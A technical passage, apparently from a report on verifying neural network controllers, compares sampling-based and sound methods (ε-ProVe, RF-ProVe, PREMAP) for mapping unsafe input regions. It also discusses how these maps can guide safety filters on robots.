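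The target sets in these tasks contain the inputs at which a network chooses a certain action, such as pushing the cart to the left or firing the lander's main engine, rather than the inputs at which it violates a safety rule. Such a set can fill a large part of the input space, while a policy's violations may fill 1 per cent of it or less and lie in thin slivers. At 1 per cent, only about 200 of RF-ProVe's 20,000 training points would be unsafe, and it would have to find the whole unsafe region from those. The methods might rank differently on such a task, and the coverage figures in the table are not reliable predictions for it.

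### Which errors a filter can tolerate

If a filter runs only inside boxes labelled unsafe, low coverage leaves some unsafe inputs unguarded, while impurity only wastes computing time because the filter also runs on the safe inputs in those boxes. If the filter runs everywhere except inside boxes labelled safe, impurity is dangerous because any unsafe inputs in those boxes go unguarded, and low coverage only wastes computing time.

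ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe test the purity of each box to a stated confidence, but in practice they only estimate their coverage from random points. If an engineer uses them to list unsafe boxes and switches the filter on only there, the guarantee limits how many safe states are filtered unnecessarily, but the share of unsafe states left unfiltered is only estimated. Listing safe boxes and filtering everywhere else is better, because the guarantee then limits the unsafe states left unfiltered. The barrier function built from enumerated regions has the same weakness as a list of unsafe boxes.

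With a sound method, the engineer can avoid the dangerous error of missing an unsafe state by running the filter throughout an over-approximation of the unsafe region. PREMAP can compute over-approximations, and did so much faster than under-approximations in its developers' tests. On Dubinsrejoin, an over-approximation up to 25 per cent too large took 42 seconds and used 43 polytopes, compared with 590 seconds and 677 polytopes for an under-approximation that missed up to 25 per cent of the region.

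That advantage may shrink when the target region is small. If an action's region fills more than 80 per cent of the input space, the whole space is an over-approximation less than 25 per cent too large, so the method has nothing to prove. If only 1 per cent of inputs are unsafe, a 25 per cent tolerance means enclosing them in 1.25 per cent of the space, and the method has to prove that the other 98.75 per cent is safe. A looser tolerance is more sensible here, because an over-approximation five times the size of the unsafe region would still leave the filter inactive in 95 per cent of the space.

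### How often the policy would be unguarded

Suppose 1 per cent of a controller's inputs are unsafe, and the engineer's list of unsafe boxes covers 90 per cent of them. The list then misses 0.1 per cent of the input space. If the controller makes 20 decisions a second and receives all inputs equally often, it will receive an unsafe input that is not on the list once every 50 seconds on average.

Suppose the engineer lists safe boxes instead, and they fill 80 per cent of the input space, each at least 99.5 per cent pure. Up to 0.5 per cent of the space they cover may be unsafe, which is 0.4 per cent of the whole input space. The controller could then encounter an unguarded unsafe input up to 288 times an hour, or once every 12.5 seconds. If only 1 per cent of the whole space is unsafe, the boxes could contain two fifths of the unsafe inputs and still meet the purity guarantee.

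Neither map seems good enough for a robot without other protection. However, 72 is an estimate of what would happen, whereas 288 is an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower. The exact check of ε-ProVe's boxes for one small network shows how much lower. The safe boxes filled 31 per cent of the input square, so the guarantee allowed about 0.16 per cent of the square to be unguarded, or one unsafe input every 32 seconds at 20 decisions a second.

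Marzari and colleagues found unsafe inputs in only two of the 252 boxes, and together these inputs filled about five billionths of the square. If all inputs were equally likely, a controller would receive an unsafe one about every 112 days. The guarantee overstated the exposure by a factor of about 300,000. The network had two inputs, and the gap may be smaller for other networks, but the example suggests that purity limits poorly estimate what a map leaves unguarded.

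An engineer can get a much stronger guarantee by testing the finished map as a whole. If ten million fresh random points from the boxes labelled safe are all safe, the engineer can be 99.9 per cent confident that less than 0.00007 per cent of those boxes' total volume is unsafe. If the boxes fill 80 per cent of the space, that means less than one unguarded unsafe input a day. Running a million points through the ACAS Xu networks took about half a second, so the test would take a few seconds. If any point is unsafe, the engineer can relabel its box as unsafe and repeat the test with new points.

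### Why volume misstates real visits

These figures assume that the controller receives all inputs equally often, which does not happen on a real robot. In Particle World, fewer than 3 per cent of the input combinations are geometrically possible. If the unguarded 0.1 per cent of the space consisted only of possible inputs, it would make up 3.6 per cent of them. The robot would then receive an unguarded input every 1.4 seconds instead of every 50, assuming it received all possible inputs equally often. If the unguarded part consisted only of impossible inputs, the robot would never receive one.

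A policy visits some possible inputs far more often than others. Corsi and colleagues recorded how often the robot was in a region where their shield was on. For their five Mapless Navigation policies, which differed only in their random seed for training, this was 1.3, 2.1, 3.4, 53.1 and 61.7 per cent of steps. In Particle World, the policy that spent the most time in such regions, 44.5 per cent of its steps, was the one that an always-on shield corrected least often. Corsi and colleagues note that the size of the unsafe regions does not necessarily correlate with the number of interventions.

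The filter can also change where the robot goes. Boxes fit slanted boundaries badly, so the unsafe inputs missing from a list of unsafe boxes probably lie mostly along the edge of the unsafe region. A filter that stops the robot at the edge of a listed box may keep it close to those inputs. Because successive decisions are similar, unguarded inputs would come in bursts, with long gaps between them.

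One remedy is to give more weight to inputs the robot is likely to receive. PREMAP2 accepts a weight $w(x)$ for every input and uses it when estimating coverage and deciding which region to refine next. The weights do not affect the proofs, so badly chosen weights cannot put an unsafe input into a region that PREMAP2 has proved safe.

Weighting works badly when the robot uses only a small part of the input space, because most random points then count for almost nothing. Björklund and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size,

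$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If the robot spends all its time in a thousandth of the space and visits that part evenly, 10,000 random points give an effective sample size of only about ten. In a test with realistic weights on income data, Björklund and colleagues got effective sample sizes of 4 to 7 per cent of the number of points drawn, and the results varied slightly from run to run.

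Drawing points from recorded runs of the policy with the filter on would be more efficient. The tolerance rule still applies if the points are independent, for example if the engineer takes one randomly chosen moment from each of many runs. The resulting guarantee covers the inputs the robot meets in those conditions. It no longer holds if the arena, the policy or the filter changes, whereas a proof about a box holds for the same network in any arena.

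### Inputs and network size

The computation needed to build a sound map depends strongly on the range of inputs it must cover. In PREMAP's Dubinsrejoin tests, widening the range of one input from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6 raised the number of polytopes from 211 to 409 and then 677, roughly in proportion. Widening all eight inputs threefold would multiply the volume of the input region by more than 6,000, and the number of polytopes would probably grow far more steeply than it did for one input.

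Splitting by neurons makes PREMAP less sensitive to the number of inputs. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, it mapped the effect of small changes to all 784 pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP covered the whole target region with two polytopes in three seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75 per cent. Each map covers only small changes to one image. It might help an engineer check how a camera-based policy responds to small disturbances, but a filter would need a map for every image the camera could produce.

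Larger networks are also harder to map soundly. Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin both have eight inputs, but the Dubinsrejoin network has four times as many neurons per layer, and its target set has six output conditions instead of three. PREMAP needed seven times as many polytopes to reach 75 per cent coverage on Dubinsrejoin.

Sampling methods only run the network, so a larger network slows them in proportion to the time of one run. They are more sensitive to the shape of the region. ε-ProVe took about a minute on two navigation networks with 22 inputs, but more than four minutes on Dubinsrejoin, which has only eight. The number of inputs therefore does not determine the running time by itself, because a boundary that slants in many directions needs many boxes even when there are few inputs.

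### Looking up the current input

A filter that relies on a map must check at every decision whether the current input lies in one of the map's regions. A box with eight inputs has 16 bounds, so searching ε-ProVe's 4,929 boxes for Dubinsrejoin could take up to 79,000 comparisons. That worst case is about as much work as running the policy network, which takes about 70,000 multiplications. RF-ProVe makes at most five cuts to form a box, so its 136 boxes need at most 680 comparisons.

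The number of boxes matters much less if the engineer keeps the record of how ε-ProVe made them. ε-ProVe starts with one region and cuts it repeatedly, so the cuts form a tree. To find the box that contains an input, the program checks which side of the first cut the input is on, then does the same for the next cut on that side until no cuts remain. With a limit of 18 cuts, this takes at most 18 comparisons, however many boxes there are. Corsi and colleagues searched a list and had to merge their 60,000 or so unsafe boxes to shorten it. A tree would probably have made the merging unnecessary and kept the shield from running in the safe areas that merging adds.

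PREMAP's regions also form a tree when it cuts the input ranges, but the last step takes longer because the program has to test the input against the slanted sides of the polytope in the matching part of the tree. For Dubinsrejoin, this test requires up to six sums of eight products each, which is still far less computation than running the network.

RF-ProVe's boxes come from many trees and can overlap, so the program has to search a list of them. Because RF-ProVe returns so few boxes, the list is faster to search and easier for an engineer to read when looking for a pattern in the policy's mistakes.

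### Remaking the map after retraining

Most of the time needed to remake a map after retraining goes to the proof. Corsi and colleagues trained about 250 Particle World policies. Mapping them all by sampling, at about six minutes each, would have taken about 26 hours. Proving all the maps, at about two hours each, would have taken another three weeks.

An engineer can avoid most of this by matching the method to the stage of development. Random points are enough to rank 250 policies by how much of the input space is unsafe, which takes about two minutes at half a second per policy. The engineer can then map the unsafe regions of the best few by sampling, retrain them on those regions, and save the proof for the policy that will run on the robot.

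A certificate for a backup controller does not depend on the policy, so an engineer who retrains the policy every week has to train the certificate only once.

### Sampling first and proving afterwards

A verifier can map the safe inputs without sampling by splitting the input space into boxes until it can label each one. It spends most of its work on boxes near the boundary that contain both safe and unsafe inputs. Testing a few random points in each box identifies most of these mixed boxes almost immediately, whereas the verifier has to solve a hard problem for each.

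Sampling also leaves the verifier with boxes that it can usually prove safe. A box that is 1 per cent unsafe has practically no chance of passing a test with 3,500 random points, so the boxes that reach the verifier are safe or very nearly so. For the small network with 252 boxes that passed sampling, a proof would have rejected two, which together fill less than 0.002 per cent of the square. The engineer would have been certain that the other 250 were safe and lost almost no coverage.

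The same order helps when training a certificate. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* reports that, on the cart and pole, the average number of attempted proofs fell from 4.7 to 2 when the program searched for whole regions of violations instead of single points. The final proof also took 5 seconds instead of 22. On the robot arm, there were also fewer attempts, but the final proof took longer, perhaps because the certified region was much larger.

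Sampling does not speed up the verifier. If a policy network is so large that the verifier cannot prove that even a small safe box is safe, the engineer has to keep the filter on in that box or accept the statistical guarantee.

### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank many policies | Random points over the whole input space | Gives no locations |
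| Find regions for retraining | RF-ProVe or ε-ProVe | Can miss small regions |
| Rest a slow filter where the policy is safe | ε-ProVe, then a verifier on the safe boxes | Hours of proof for each new policy |
| Run a filter only near unsafe inputs | A sound over-approximation, for example from PREMAP | May be much too large if few inputs are unsafe |
| Protect a machine with momentum | A verified certificate for a backup controller | Needs an accurate model with few state variables |

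Sampling alone is enough when a mislabelled input cannot cause an accident. This is true when the map only guides retraining, or when a sound filter runs at every step and the engineer only wants to know where it will intervene. Sampling may also be acceptable for a slow, light robot that can bump into a wall without harm. For a robot that can injure someone, basing the filter on sampled boxes is hard to justify unless the verifier cannot check them, because each policy needs to be verified only once.

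A sound method alone is enough when the network is small and the region has a simple shape. PREMAP2 produced its result on VCAS in less than a second, so sampling first would have saved almost no time. Computing a sound map can even be faster than getting a yes-or-no answer. For one question about the cart and pole, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to find that the network does not always choose the required action. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to return two polytopes in which the network always chooses that action, and these covered 94.9 per cent of all the inputs for which it does.

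Engineers can also skip the methods in the table for the parts of the input space where the rule alone is enough to establish safety. In Particle World, these parts make up about 80 per cent of the input space, provided that no output exceeds 1. The engineer can identify them by comparing the four distance readings with 0.055, and can leave the filter off there. This part of the map stays valid after retraining as long as the outputs keep to the same limit. The mapping methods are then needed only for the remaining 20 per cent, where a wall is close enough for the policy's choice to matter.
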